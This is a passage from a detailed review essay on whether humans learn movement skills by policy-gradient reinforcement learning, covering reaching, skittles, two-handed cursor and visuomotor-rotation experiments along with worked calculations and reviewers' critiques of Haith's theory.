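A reach has a length and a shape as well as a direction. If a single score covers all of them, the learner has to work out which feature was responsible. REINFORCE handles this crudely, by reinforcing every random variation that accompanied a good result and letting the irrelevant ones cancel out over many trials. Each additional feature therefore adds noise. If a person varies d features independently, the square of the total random wandering is about d times as large as with one feature, but each trial still gives only one score.

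Dam, Kording and Wei (2013), in *Credit Assignment during Movement Reinforcement Learning*, asked 16 people to match invisible curves by sliding a stylus across a table. After each attempt they saw a score between 0 and 50 cents, based on how close they had come. The score gave them more information than a hit or a miss would, but it didn't show which way they had missed. For eight people, the movement's direction had a weight of 0.8 in the score and its curvature 0.2, and for the other eight these weights were reversed. Everyone made 25 attempts at each of 50 curves.

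People learned the more heavily weighted feature faster. When direction counted most, the time constant was 3.3 attempts for direction and 8.1 for curvature. When curvature counted most, it was 3.7 for curvature and 11.8 for direction. A gradient learner would also learn the more heavily weighted feature faster, because the score changes faster along it.

But Dam and colleagues fitted a Bayesian learner rather than a gradient rule. It keeps a map of how likely each combination of direction and curvature is to be the target, updates the map after every score, and gradually forgets. The model explained 43% of the variance in people's attempts when direction counted most and 50% when curvature did. They didn't compare it with another model because they knew of no good one for this kind of task. The fit shows that a learner with a map describes these people reasonably well, but not that it describes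 them better than policy-gradient learning would.

The payment scheme makes the comparison even harder. Participants were paid only for the highest of their 25 scores on each curve, so a poor attempt didn't reduce their pay. A learner following the policy gradient of the average score would tend to settle near a good movement, but this scheme rewards continued experimentation. It would therefore be wrong to assume that participants were maximising their average score.

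With only hits and misses, learning several features at once is much harder. In *Learning a reach trajectory based on binary reward feedback*, van der Kooij, van Mastrigt and colleagues (2021) had people copy lines in virtual reality without seeing their hand. The experimenters relied on the errors people naturally make in this task rather than adding a rotation. The first experiment, with 78 people, used a straight line that sloped away in depth, and success depended on its slant, its length or both. The second, with 60 people, used a curved line, and in its final learning phase success depended on the whole path. Each experiment had three learning phases of 50 trials.

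In the first experiment, the groups who knew what the feedback measured reduced their errors in slant, length and the two combined. However, the Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, were only 1.4 to 1.9 in favour of learning. In the second experiment, none of the errors fell, and the Bayes factors were 0.34 to 0.6. Van der Kooij and colleagues call both sets of evidence "anecdotal" and say that they should have thought harder about sample size. The results are consistent with extra features slowing the learner down, but they would also be unsurprising if the two tasks were equally learnable.

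Groups that received feedback on one feature at a time provided a more informative result. Such feedback should help a policy-gradient learner, because variation in length can no longer cause a miss when the slant is good. Yet people learned neither slant nor length better when it was the only feature that counted, with moderate evidence against a benefit (Bayes factors of 0.13 and 0.11). The comparison was not entirely fair, since the group that always received combined feedback started with larger errors and so had more room to improve.

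People who receive only success feedback may also search for the target within a single movement. In *Correcting for natural visuo-proprioceptive matching errors based on reward*, Kuling, de Brouwer and colleagues (2018) gave people up to ten seconds to move their unseen hand until the target turned green. Errors that had averaged about 4 cm almost disappeared immediately. A person who can search this way doesn't need to estimate a gradient from one attempt to the next, so hit-or-miss feedback doesn't guarantee policy-gradient learning.

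When the feedback stopped, participants in Kuling and colleagues' study drifted back to their original errors, just as they did after training with a visible cursor. But in Therrien and colleagues' rotation task, healthy young adults retained more of what they had learned from hits and misses than from a cursor. The results may differ because Kuling's participants were correcting natural errors rather than an imposed rotation.

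### Do more variable people learn faster?

Exploration provides the information that a policy-gradient learner needs, but whether more variable people should learn faster depends on which gradient they follow.

Suppose that the reward rises in a straight line near the current aim, with slope s. Expected reward is then c + s(a − μ), where c is the average reward at the aim. Since deviations from the aim average zero and their squares average σ², the average change in the aim under the plain gradient is

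E[Δμ] = α E[(r − b)(a − μ)] / σ² = α s σ² / σ² = α s

The variance cancels, so a person who varies twice as much learns no faster. The natural gradient leaves out the division by σ², which gives

E[Δμ] = α s σ²

Under this rule a person with twice the standard deviation learns four times as fast.

The data from Cashaback and colleagues could help to distinguish natural-gradient from plain-gradient learning. They scaled the slope to each person's variability, so s = k/σ. Measured in standard deviations, the average step is then αk for a natural-gradient learner and αk/σ² for a plain-gradient learner. If people had similar learning rates, they should all have climbed at the same pace under the natural gradient, but more variable people should have climbed more slowly under the plain gradient.

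A straight slope also hides the harm that motor noise can do. In the task that Therrien and colleagues designed, a reach earned a reward if it went further in the required direction than the average of the last ten, up to an outer limit. Let σₑ be the standard deviation of exploration and σₘ that of motor noise. If the boundary between hit and miss is exactly at the current aim and the outer limit is far away, the natural-gradient step averages

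α σₑ² / √( 2π(σₑ² + σₘ²) )

For the plain gradient, the σₑ² in the numerator disappears. Both kinds of variability blur the boundary between hit and miss, which flattens the slope, but the learner can learn only from the exploration. The table shows the average step when the learning rates are set so that both learners start out equal.

| Exploration | Motor noise | Natural-gradient step | Plain-gradient step |
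|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 2° | 0.56° | 0.56° |
| 4° | 2° | 1.43° | 0.36° |
| 2° | 4° | 0.36° | 0.36° |

Doubling the exploration speeds up the natural-gradient learner and slows the plain-gradient learner. Doubling the motor noise slows both. Total variability is the same in the last two rows, yet the natural-gradient learner is four times as fast in one as in the other. A correlation between people's overall variability and their speed of learning could therefore be positive or negative, depending on where the variability comes from.

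Therrien and colleagues tested this distinction in 12 people with degeneration of the cerebellum (a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement), 12 healthy people of similar age, and a group of healthy young adults. Everyone had to learn a 15° rotation from hits and misses. The young adults learned most and the patients least, once the analysis allowed for the number of reaches that had counted. When the feedback stopped, the patients kept what they had learned from hits and misses, but they immediately lost what they had learned with a visible cursor.

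In the fitted model, these differences came from the balance between exploration and motor noise. Patients explored about as much as healthy people their age but had more motor noise. Young adults explored more than the older healthy group but had no more motor noise. Patients and young adults had similar total variability, yet the young adults learned far more, as the calculation above predicts for natural-gradient learners.

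However, Therrien and colleagues did not measure exploration independently. Their model estimated it partly from how far each person's aim moved after a hit, so people who learned little would tend to receive low estimates. They acknowledge that the model is mathematically similar to one in which a person corrects for only a proportion of her total variability. Under that alternative, a patient could sense her deviations perfectly well but learn less from them.

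Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian (2018) tested the effect of motor noise more directly in *Increasing Motor Noise Impairs Reinforcement Learning in Healthy Individuals*, by adding noise while healthy people learned to rotate their reaches. The added noise impaired their learning. But Vassiliadis, Derosiere and Duque (2019), in *Beyond Motor Noise*, point out that healthy people still learned much better than the patients, even when the added noise matched the patients' own. They conclude that motor noise can't fully explain the patients' impairment, and argue that the cerebellum may contribute directly to learning from reward.

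Cashaback and colleagues' rule makes the opposite prediction about natural motor noise. It assumes that people can sense equal shares of their motor noise and their exploration, so in simulations an increase in either made learning faster. If people can't sense motor noise, as Therrien and colleagues assume, only exploration should help. The added-noise experiment can't show which assumption is right, because the experimenters added the noise and people may be better at sensing variation that arises in their own bodies. In *Predicting explorative motor learning using decision-making and motor noise*, which used another exploratory task, participants with more motor noise adapted less, which favours Therrien and colleagues' account.

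The wider dispute began with a 2014 study by Wu and colleagues. According to Therrien and colleagues, it found that people who varied more in the rewarded feature later learned better, which suggested that the brain might produce variability on purpose. Cashaback and colleagues note that some studies of learning from visible errors found that variability helps, while others found that it hurts. This conflict matters little for policy gradients, because error-based learning doesn't depend on exploration. Wu's result with rewards fits natural-gradient learning better than plain gradient learning, provided that the people who varied more were exploring more and didn't just have higher learning rates.

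### Trying something different after a miss

People's reaches tend to vary more after a miss than after a hit. Cashaback and colleagues built this into their rule, drawing on a 2015 proposal by Pekny and colleagues that people explore more when rewards are less likely. With reaches measured in units of each person's initial standard deviation, the fitted spread rises from 0.81 after a hit to about 1.21 after a miss. The model of the rats' learning also increases exploration when results over about the last five trials have been poor.

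Policy-gradient rules can adjust the spread of reaches as well as the aim. Haith (2026), in *Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning as a General Theory of Practice-Based Motor Skill Learning*, derives learning rules for both and uses them to simulate three published experiments. One could argue that such a rule predicts more variability after a miss, because a worse-than-expected result close to the aim is a reason to try reaches farther from it, or that it doesn't, because REINFORCE has no special response to failure.

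The worked example from the first section can be used to check. The standard deviation is 2°, the learning rate 0.4 and the baseline 0.5, so a miss brings a prediction error of −0.5. After a miss only 1° from the aim, the log standard deviation changes by

0.4 × (−0.5) × (1/4 − 1) = +0.15

and the spread widens to about 2.32°. A miss 3° from the aim, as in the original example, lowers the log standard deviation by 0.25 and narrows the spread to about 1.56°. The dividing line is one standard deviation from the aim. With the natural gradient both changes are half as large, but they have the same signs.

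The average effect of a miss therefore depends on where the misses fall. If a person is aiming in the wrong place and hits the target only with her wildest reaches, most of her misses will be close to her aim, and they will widen her spread. Misses will narrow the spread of someone already aiming at the centre of the target, because most of them will be far from her aim. The two effects cancel on a straight slope or if rewards are random. REINFORCE can therefore produce more variability after a miss, but not as a general rule, and with a baseline of 0 it predicts no change after a miss.

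A richer policy might do better. If a person treats "I have just missed" as a separate situation, she can learn a different spread of reaches for it, and a larger spread after a miss might well help when the target keeps moving. This would still be policy-gradient learning, but she would have to learn to increase the spread through experience, in the experiment or before it. Cashaback and colleagues' rule includes this increase from the first trial.

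Measuring the effect is difficult because learning also makes successive reaches differ. Researchers often estimate exploration from how much each reach differs from the last. They assume that people have no reason to explore after a hit, so they subtract the squared changes after hits from those after misses and attribute the remainder to exploration. Van Mastrigt and colleagues, who had proposed a method of this kind, later tested it on simulated learners whose exploration they knew. They report that it has "severe limitations" and offer a revised version.

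A short calculation shows how such a method can go wrong. Take a natural-gradient learner with the same learning rate and baseline as before, whose spread stays at exactly 2°, and who senses all of it. After a hit her aim moves a fifth of the way towards the last reach, so the next reach tends to land closer to it. After a miss the aim moves away by the same fraction. On a straight slope, the mean squared change from one reach to the next is

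4 × (1 + 0.8²) = 6.56 after a hit

4 × (1 + 1.2²) = 9.76 after a miss

in squared degrees. The typical change is about 2.6° after a hit and 3.1° after a miss, so she appears to explore more after failing even though her spread never changes. A learner who follows hits and ignores misses shows the same pattern, because only the hits draw her next reach closer to the last one.

Simple policy-gradient learning would therefore produce larger changes after misses even without extra exploration. To find out whether people's spread increases after a miss, experimenters would have to estimate the aim on each trial and measure the next reach from that aim. They could then separate misses near the aim from misses far from it. REINFORCE predicts that the spread will widen after misses near the aim and narrow after those far from it, whereas Cashaback and colleagues' rule predicts the same increase after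 both.

Learning from reward alone may also be rare outside the laboratory. *Isolating Error-based and Reward-based Learning Mechanisms in a Real-World Task* (Haar, Nardi and colleagues, 2026) studies people playing pool in virtual reality, and starts from the premise that learning from errors and learning from rewards occur together in real tasks. A pool player sees which side of the pocket the ball went, so she may not learn as people do in these experiments, where the reward was their only information about which way to move.

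## Practising a movement skill over thousands of trials

Most of the hit-or-miss experiments lasted a few hundred reaches, and people only had to redirect a movement they could already make. Someone learning to serve a tennis ball practises thousands of serves, sees where each one lands, and becomes more consistent as well as more accurate. Haith proposes that people learn such skills by policy gradients, and supports this with simulations of three tasks that people had practised in earlier experiments.

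Most existing theories of motor learning describe error-based learning. Haith accepts that they explain well how people adapt familiar movements to a disturbance, but a beginner may lack the internal model that error-based learning requires. These theories also predict only shifts in the average movement, whereas practice makes people less variable too. Shmuelof, Krakauer and Mazzoni (2012), in *How is a motor skill learned?*, described skill learning as a slow reduction in variability, distinct from the faster learning that removes systematic errors. REINFORCE needs no internal model, and it can change the variability of movements as well as their average.

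### One rule for three tasks

Haith's simulated learner draws each movement from a bell curve, receives a graded score and uses REINFORCE to adjust both the aim and the spread. Its baseline is a running average of scores in which the latest counts for 5%. Haith also limits how far the aim can move after a single attempt, an idea he takes from a machine-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization. After a big surprise, the aim therefore shifts less than it would under strict REINFORCE.

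The learner follows the plain gradient, whereas most of the models fitted to hits and misses in effect took natural-gradient steps. The plain gradient depends on the units used to measure actions, and in the skittles and cursor tasks Haith measures actions in multiples of their initial spread.

| | Skittles | Two-handed cursor | Arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | 9 people, about 2,000 throws | 13 people, about 2,500 trials | about 1,000 trials per person |
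| Action | angle and speed of release | movements of both hands | six intermediate goals for the wrist |
| Reward | closeness of the ball to the skittle | closeness of the cursor to the target | staying near the centre of the channel, moving smoothly and stopping at the end |
| Learning rate | 0.07 | 0.1 for the aim, 0.02 for the spread | 0.2 |
| Starting policy | random | matched to each person's early trials | goals along the middle of the arc, with a spread that roughly matches people's early performance |

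Haith chose the learning rates so that the simulated learners improved at about the same pace as people. He gives no statistical measure of how closely the curves match, and he doesn't fit a rival model to the same data.

### Skittles: first the aim, then the spread

In the pub game of skittles, a player swings a ball on a string around a post to knock over a pin. Müller and Sternad designed a virtual version in which the player swivels a paddle and presses a button to release the ball. The angle and speed at release determine the ball's path. Several combinations of the two will hit the pin, because a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

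Researchers who use this task divide a player's shortfall into three costs. For a block of 60 throws, they calculate how much closer to the skittle the ball would have passed, on average, after each of three changes. The tolerance cost is the gain from shifting every throw by the same amount, so it measures how wrong the mean is. The noise cost is the gain from scaling the spread of the throws around their mean, usually by shrinking it. The covariance cost is the gain from pairing the same angles and speeds differently.

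A small example shows why the pairing matters. Suppose the ball misses by the size of the sum of the angle error and the speed error, in suitable units. A player makes three throws, with both errors at +1 in the first, 0 in the second and −1 in the third. The misses are 2, 0 and 2, an average of 1.33. Shifting all three throws by the same amount wouldn't reduce the average, so the tolerance cost is zero. But if the player had combined the fast release with the small angle and the slow release with the large one, every throw would have hit, so the covariance cost is 1.33. The noise cost is also 1.33, because three identical throws at the mean would have hit. The costs overlap, so they don't add up to the total shortfall.

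The nine people in the skittles data reduced the tolerance cost quickly. Their noise and covariance costs fell more gradually, and noise contributed slightly more to the improvement. Haith's simulated learner reduced the costs in almost the same way, but was slower to find a good mean. He attributes the delay to the learner's random starting policy, since people probably start with some intuition about how a swinging ball behaves.

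A simpler task with one dimension shows why policy-gradient learning produces this order. Suppose the target is at 0, the aim is a distance μ to its right, the spread is σ, and the reward is minus the distance by which the attempt misses. The average changes under the plain gradient are then

Δμ = −α [ P(right) − P(left) ]

Δlog σ = −0.8 α σ exp(−μ² / 2σ²)

where P(right) and P(left) are the chances of landing on each side of the target. If the aim is three spreads away, nearly every attempt lands on the right, so the aim moves at almost full speed. The exponential is only about 0.01, so the spread hardly narrows. Once the aim reaches the target, the two sides balance and the aim stops moving on average, while the spread narrows at its full rate.

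That full rate is proportional to σ, so it falls as the learner becomes more consistent. If she takes 100 attempts to halve her spread, she will need another 200 to halve it again and another 400 to halve it a third time. This matches the everyday observation that practice brings smaller and smaller gains.

However, many other learners would also correct their aim before reducing their variability. When the aim is far off, variability barely affects the average distance from the target, because attempts that land farther away cancel out those that land closer. Any learner who works first on the largest source of error will therefore start with the aim.

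### People's head start with the two-handed cursor

In the second task, from *De novo motor learning of a bimanual control task over multiple days* (Haith, Yang and colleagues, 2021), people steered a cursor with both hands using an awkward mapping. Moving the left hand forwards or backwards moved the cursor sideways, and moving the right hand sideways moved it forwards or backwards. People knew how the mapping worked but still struggled at first. After four days of practice, they were almost as good as with an ordinary cursor. They showed no aftereffects when they went back to the ordinary cursor, so Haith and colleagues concluded that they had learned a new skill rather than recalibrated an old one.

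In the simulation of this task, the learner needs a different aim for each target direction. Haith builds each aim from 31 overlapping curves spaced around the circle, each about 25° wide, and REINFORCE adjusts their weights. The baseline also depends on the direction, so that an average attempt at a difficult target doesn't count as a failure. Together, the hands can move in four dimensions, only two of which affect the cursor.

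Starting from random weights, the simulated learner mastered the task in about 2,500 trials, as people did. But it needed about 1,000 trials to become as accurate as people were at the start. Haith thinks this is because people understood the structure of the task and could reason about what to try. A policy-gradient learner that starts without prior knowledge is therefore a poor model of a person trying this task for the first time.

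Haith then started each simulated learner with a policy estimated from 120 of one person's early trials. From there, average error fell in much the same way in the model and in people. Haith also divided the error into bias, the part due to a person's average movement missing the target, and variability around that average. Most of the improvement came from lower variability. The model reproduced this too, once Haith had lowered the learning rate for the spread. When the aim and the spread had the same learning rate, the model improved faster than people.

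These adjustments leave little for the model to predict. The human data determine where the curve starts, roughly how fast it falls and how much of the fall comes from variability. The model still predicts the curve's shape, but most theories of practice would also predict a gradual decline towards a plateau.

The two learning rates also affect which gradient the learner follows. Using a rate of 0.1 for the aim and 0.02 for the spread is equivalent to using a single rate with a different metric, or measure of distance, in parameter space. Haith effectively estimated part of this metric from people's behaviour. This is legitimate, but it supports the theory only if the metric also works in other tasks, and he used equal rates in the skittles and arc simulations.

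The simulation also assumes that the reward depends on how close the cursor ends up to the target. In the experiment, people could correct their movements along the way, and a trial ended only when the cursor reached the target, so they couldn't have used the final distance to tell which attempts were better. They may instead have judged attempts by how directly the cursor set off or how long the trial took. Haith used the speed of the hands a tenth of a second into each movement to estimate where it would have ended.

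The simulation also leaves out corrections during the movement, although learning to make them was part of the skill. Haith and colleagues tested these corrections by moving the target during some reaches. People responded weakly at first, but with practice they learned to respond quickly and reliably. Haith points out that policy-gradient methods can handle a series of actions, but all three of his simulations treat a movement as a single decision.

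### Steering through an arc

In the third task, from Shmuelof and colleagues, people used their wrists to steer a cursor quickly through a narrow semicircular channel. The cursor's movement was not distorted. Over about 1,000 trials, the average path hardly changed, but people's paths became less variable and more of them stayed inside the channel.

Researchers usually interpret such improvement as better execution, meaning that the person knows from the start what movement to make and practice reduces the motor noise in it. Haith suggests that people may instead be learning to select better actions, since the exact wrist commands needed to produce the path aren't obvious, even though the path itself is.

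His simulated learner chooses six intermediate goals for each movement. A fixed controller steers the wrist towards each goal in turn for 130 milliseconds, or 780 in total. Each goal has a horizontal and a vertical position, so the policy has 12 parameters for the aim and 12 for the spread. In 100 simulated experiments, the share of paths that stayed in the channel rose over eight blocks of 120 trials, as it did in people.

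This result shows that changes in action selection could produce the improvement. It doesn't rule out a reduction in motor noise, because Haith's models include no motor noise. All of the simulated learner's variability is exploration, which REINFORCE can reduce without limit. In people, some of the variability is presumably motor noise, and a curve of successful trials can't show how much of the improvement came from changes in action selection and how much from a reduction in motor noise.

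People could improve for thousands of trials because their muscles become steadier, without any change in policy, so improvement alone is not evidence that they learn by policy gradients. An experimenter could look for evidence that people select successful movements by checking whether, after a wrist path that went unusually well, the next path is closer to it.

### The cognitive critic

People's head start suggests that conscious thought helps them learn skills. Haith argues that it may help mainly early on, because after the first few hundred trials a simple rule that cannot reason improves much as people do. This view conflicts with many theories in which thought guides the choice of movement throughout learning. It also seems to conflict with research on deliberate practice, which attributes expertise to concentrated mental effort.

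Haith proposes a reconciliation in which thought shapes the reward. He notes that a good golf shot for a beginner is very different from a good shot for an expert. A player might set a standard, judge each shot against it and raise it as she improves, while policy-gradient learning adjusts her movements. Haith calls the part of the mind that sets the standard a "cognitive critic", after the critic in actor–critic models. Coaching and self-assessment would then be important even if nobody reasons about individual movements.

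A calculation shows how much a changing standard could help. Suppose a golfer counts a shot as a success if its sideways distance from the flag is within some tolerance. The table gives the slope of her success rate, in percentage points for each spread by which her aim improves.

| Tolerance, in spreads | Slope when the aim is 2 spreads off | Slope when the aim is 0.5 spreads off |
|---|---|---|
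| 0.5 | 11 | 16 |
| 2 | 40 | 11 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.1 |

The beginner, whose aim is two spreads off, learns fastest with the middle standard. Under the strictest one, she would fail so often that improving her aim would barely change her success rate. Later, the strictest standard becomes the best, and she learns almost nothing from the most lenient one because nearly every shot succeeds.

However, Haith's simulations don't include a cognitive critic. They use a fixed reward that falls with distance, so getting closer to the target always earns more. Haith reports that the basic results were the same with squared distance. This makes the model more robust, but it also means the simulations provide no evidence that people adjust their rewards as they learn.

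*Interactive curriculum learning increases and homogenizes motor smoothness* comes closer to testing the idea. The experimenters varied the difficulty of a version of the arc task by changing the width of the channel. This curriculum made movements smoother. But changing the width changes the task as well as the standard for success, and the result doesn't show that people change their standards on their own or that they follow a policy gradient.

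The critic also makes the theory harder to refute. If the reward exists only in the learner's head and can change during practice, a theorist can explain almost any improvement by choosing a suitable sequence of rewards. An observer would have the same problem inferring what a golfer wants. A golfer who practises hitting the ball a little too far may want to hit it that far, or she may be using that distance as a temporary goal to help her hit the flag later.

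*Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* gives thought a broader role. It divides motor learning into reasoning about what actions do, refining movements, and retrieving a policy that suits the context. Haith's theory covers refining movements, and he allows for reasoning at the start, but none of his tasks requires people to recognise a familiar situation and recall a skill they learned for it.

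### The reviewers' objections

eLife published two reviews alongside Haith's preprint. The first reviewer argued that the data mainly show people moving towards a goal and becoming less variable. The reviewer found it unsurprising that the fitted model could reproduce these changes, because a Gaussian policy has an adjustable mean and covariance. The one-dimensional calculation above supports this objection, since the order in which people reduce their costs follows largely from the task.

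The objection applies less strongly to skittles than to the other tasks. In skittles, a single learning rate governs two parameters for the mean and three for the covariance, yet the three costs fall at roughly the right relative speeds. A learner with an adjustable Gaussian could, for example, have narrowed its spread too early and then been slow to improve its mean. But without another model for comparison, we cannot tell how surprising the match is.

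The same reviewer pointed out that people could see their errors in all three tasks. A skittles player sees which side of the skittle the ball passed, and a person steering a cursor sees which way it went, so they may have used the direction of the error, which REINFORCE ignores. Haith answers in the preprint that a beginner doesn't know how to turn the visible error into a better movement. That is plausible for skittles, where the swinging ball complicates the relationship between movement and error, but less convincing for the cursor, because the participants knew how their hands controlled it. Their early struggles show that this knowledge was hard to use, but it may still have guided their practice.

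An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by hiding the ball from skittles players and telling them only how far it missed. Haith's simulated learner uses only that distance, so hiding the ball would not slow its learning. If people learned much more slowly without seeing the ball, they had probably been using information that the model leaves out.

The first reviewer's main objection was that no clear prediction separates the theory from its rivals. The editors agreed. They called Haith's study "valuable" and its evidence "convincing", but said that it falls short of a "general theory of motor learning" because it doesn't explain when the framework would provide unique insights or predictions.

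REINFORCE makes distinctive predictions about how the aim should shift after each throw. But Haith compared only averages over blocks of trials, which hide these shifts.

Generalisation is how far practice at one version of a task helps with another. The cursor model can generalise because its aim comes from overlapping curves, so what the learner discovers about one target also changes her movements towards its neighbours. For curves of the width Haith used, a target 45° away receives about 49% of the change, one 90° away about 6%, and the opposite target practically none. The second reviewer thought the model couldn't generalise at all because it keeps a separate running average of reward for each target, but those averages affect only the baseline.

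Experimenters could test these predicted percentages, although they depend on a width that Haith chose. *Practice-dependent refinement of motor execution is retained and broadly transferable* (Gastrock, Nezakatiolfati and colleagues) reports that improvements in execution transferred broadly, but that the direction of movement limited the transfer. That is loosely compatible with overlapping curves. Kawano, Kouzaki and Hagio (2024), in *Generalization in de novo learning of virtual upper limb movements*, had people practise with either a small round target or a bar, which changed how they explored, and found that exploration influenced how well the skill generalised. Haith's simulations don't cover either result.

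The second reviewer also doubted that the brain could carry out the calculations as Haith wrote them. The rule compares the movement the learner made with the one she would have made without exploration, so the brain would need both a noisy and a noise-free version of each command. The reviewer mentioned two earlier papers with more realistic rules for the mean. The reviewer also thought Haith's method of adjusting the covariance in skittles, through the length and angle of its axes, was artificial, and called the series of goals in the arc model "somewhat 'forced'". The reviewer rightly disputed Haith's claim that the basic rule doesn't increase variability after failure.

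As biological support, Haith notes that rats need the dopamine pathways to their motor cortex to learn dexterous skills, and that dopamine neurons appear to signal reward prediction errors. He infers that the motor cortex probably holds the policy. This evidence suggests that reward signals reach a suitable brain area, but it doesn't show that synapses there change as REINFORCE requires.

### After the reviews

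Haith first posted the preprint in October 2025, and eLife published it with the reviews on 18 March 2026. In August 2026 the journal still marked it "Not revised" and showed no reply from Haith. No experiment designed to test the theory against a rival theory seems to have appeared since.

An earlier study, *Reinforcement learning in motor skill acquisition* (Bacelar, Lohse and colleagues, 2024), tested one part of the theory. It analysed brain recordings from 134 people who threw bean bags at a target with their non-dominant hand. A board hid the target, and after half of the 100 practice throws a screen showed where the bag had landed. The study measured the reward positivity, a brain response that occurs about a quarter to a third of a second after feedback. Many researchers treat it as a sign of a reward prediction error. The response varied with the accuracy of the throw, and people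 who threw well were more sensitive to unexpected results.

Bacelar and colleagues also expected people with a larger average response during practice to throw better the next day. They did not. Haith's model gives a reason to expect a relationship. Its baseline b changes after each trial by 0.05(r − b), so adding up the changes over all the practice trials gives

sum of prediction errors = 20 × (final baseline − initial baseline)

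A learner whose prediction errors are larger on average has therefore raised her expectations more. If her expectations were accurate at the start, she has also improved more, and if she keeps what she learned, she should do better the next day than a learner who started at the same level but had smaller average errors.

The missing relationship is only weak evidence against the theory, since either of those conditions may fail. People may begin with unrealistic expectations or forget overnight. The brain response is also an indirect measure of prediction error. In addition, the screen showed people the direction of each miss, so they could have improved without relying on reward.

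Pool players probably learn from errors and rewards together, and changing their feedback may not separate the two kinds of learning. In *Motor learning mechanisms are not modified by feedback manipulations*, Nardi, Faisal and Haar (2025) had 32 people play pool in virtual reality with laboratory-style changes to the visual feedback. They concluded that these changes did not alter how people learned. If they are right, even hiding the direction of the error might not isolate policy-gradient learning in a realistic task.

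Garibbo, Aitchison and Costa, in *Integrating Reward- and Error- Based Learning via Action Gradients*, propose a model that combines reward and error signals into a single change in the action. They report that it reproduces a wide range of behaviour from motor-learning tasks with rewards, visible errors or both. Skittles players have both signals, so this model is a more natural alternative to Haith's than a purely error-based learner. Fitting the two models to the same throws would show whether the direction of a miss helps to predict the next throw after accounting for the score.

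## Adapting to distorted vision, where learning can make results worse

Pool and skittles players can see which way they missed, so their improvement doesn't show whether they learned from the direction of the miss or only from the result. Experimenters can separate the two by distorting what people see of their movements. The most common distortion is a visuomotor rotation, in which a person reaches for a target with her hand hidden while a cursor moves at a fixed angle to the hand's direction. If the cursor goes 30° to the left of her hand's direction, she has to reach 30° to the right of the target for the cursor to hit it.

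People compensate for rotated vision partly by deliberately aiming away from the target and partly through implicit adaptation, which is automatic recalibration. This recalibration persists, so when the experimenters remove the rotation and ask people to reach straight for the target, their hands still veer to one side. *Mechanisms of Human Motor Learning Do Not Function Independently* (Therrien and Wong, 2022) calls this aftereffect the most reliable measure of how much implicit adaptation has changed behaviour.

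### Error correction as a gradient step

In the standard model of adaptation, the hand's direction shifts a little after every trial. If x is the shift so far and e is the error still visible on the screen, the next shift is

A x + B e

where A is the share of the old shift that the person retains and B is the learning rate. With a 30° rotation, A = 0.98 and B = 0.1, the hand shifts by 3° after one trial and 5.6° after two. It levels off at 25°, where each trial's forgetting cancels its correction.

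The correction is a gradient step. Let u be the direction of the hand and y the direction of the cursor, both measured from the target. The slope of half the squared error, y²/2, with respect to the hand's direction is y × dy/du, so a learner who descends this slope changes her movement by

Δu = −B y (dy/du)

A rotation adds the same angle to every movement, so dy/du is 1 however large the rotation is, and the step becomes −By, the correction in the standard model. But the learner can't work out dy/du from the error alone. She has to already know which way a change in her command will move the cursor, or find out by experience.

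Mirror reversal makes this knowledge wrong. If a mirror flips the view about a line through the target, then y = −u and dy/du = −1. A learner who still assumes dy/du = 1 will correct in the wrong direction. With the values of A and B above, her error grows by 8% per trial, so an error of 2° becomes 9.3° after 20 trials.

REINFORCE needs no such assumption, because it compares only actions and rewards. Suppose that the reward is −y²/2, that the aim is μ and that the rotation is p. The average changes in the aim, leaving out forgetting, are then:

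| Learner | Under rotation | Under mirror reversal |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | −α(μ + p) | −αμ |
| Error correction that assumes dy/du = 1 | −B(μ + p) | +Bμ |

When vision is rotated, REINFORCE and the error-correcting learner move in the same direction on average, although REINFORCE is noisier. A smooth learning curve in the ordinary rotation task is therefore poor evidence for either. When vision is mirror-reversed, REINFORCE reduces the error, while the error-correcting learner increases it.

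### A strategy that works and then fails

Adaptation can also work against reward under an ordinary rotation, if people already know how to counter it. In *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (2006), Mazzoni and Krakauer divided 18 people into two groups and had them move a cursor with their wrists to one of eight targets spaced 45° apart around a circle. The experimenters rotated the cursor's movement 45° anticlockwise. After two large misses, the experimenters told one group about the rotation and advised them to aim at the next target clockwise.

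The advice immediately reduced errors almost to zero, but the errors grew as people carried on. The cursor drifted away from the target they wanted to hit and towards the one they were aiming at. Adaptation was reducing the gap between the aim and the cursor, even though the strategy depended on that gap.

When the experimenters told people to drop the strategy and aim at the real target, with the rotation still on, they missed by only 19° on average instead of 45°. They also showed large aftereffects once the rotation was gone. Over the first 24 movements, they had adapted about as fast as the group that faced the same rotation without a strategy. Using the strategy without a rotation left no aftereffect, so the strategy alone could not have caused the drift. Everyone in the strategy group said they were frustrated at getting worse, and nobody understood why.

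Chance can make a REINFORCE learner worse for a while, but here the errors grew steadily in one direction, even though people could see that they were missing. This result counts against even the weak claim that practice raises expected reward, at least for this part of learning. An observer who assumed that each change moved people towards their goal might wrongly conclude that they wanted to hit the neighbouring target.

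However, the instructions tied people to one fixed strategy. *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, a later study with 30 participants, concludes that changing the strategy can restore success when implicit learning goes wrong. Mazzoni and Krakauer had already found that people's movements became more variable late in training, perhaps because they were looking for another strategy.

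### A cursor to ignore

In *Characteristics of Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation Revealed by Task-irrelevant Clamped Feedback* (2017), Morehead, Taylor and colleagues removed the conflict between two targets. They fixed, or clamped, the cursor's direction at 45° from the target, so the cursor moved outwards with the hand but always along the same line. They explained this to ten participants and told them to ignore the cursor and reach straight for the target. Over 240 reaches, the participants' hands still shifted 15.5° away from the cursor. The participants were surprised to discover this when accurate feedback returned.

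Two other groups of ten saw an ordinary 45° rotation. One group tried to make the cursor hit the target, and the other ignored the cursor.

| Group | Shift at the end of training | Aftereffect |
|---|---|---|
| Compensated for the rotation | 42.3° | 12.3° |
| Ignored the rotation | 14.1° | 14.1° |
| Ignored the clamped cursor | 15.5° | 14.6° |

The aftereffects were similar even though the groups had different goals. The group that compensated had almost overcome the rotation, and subtracting its aftereffect from its total shift suggests that about 30° came from deliberate aiming.

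People adapted under the clamp even though nothing they did could change where the cursor went, so adaptation can happen without any improvement to reward. Policy-gradient learners with no informative reward might each wander, but nothing would push them as a group in one direction. The clamp doesn't show that adaptation overrides reward, because people couldn't see their hands and so got no signal that they were missing. Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment is stronger evidence that it does, because people saw their results get worse.

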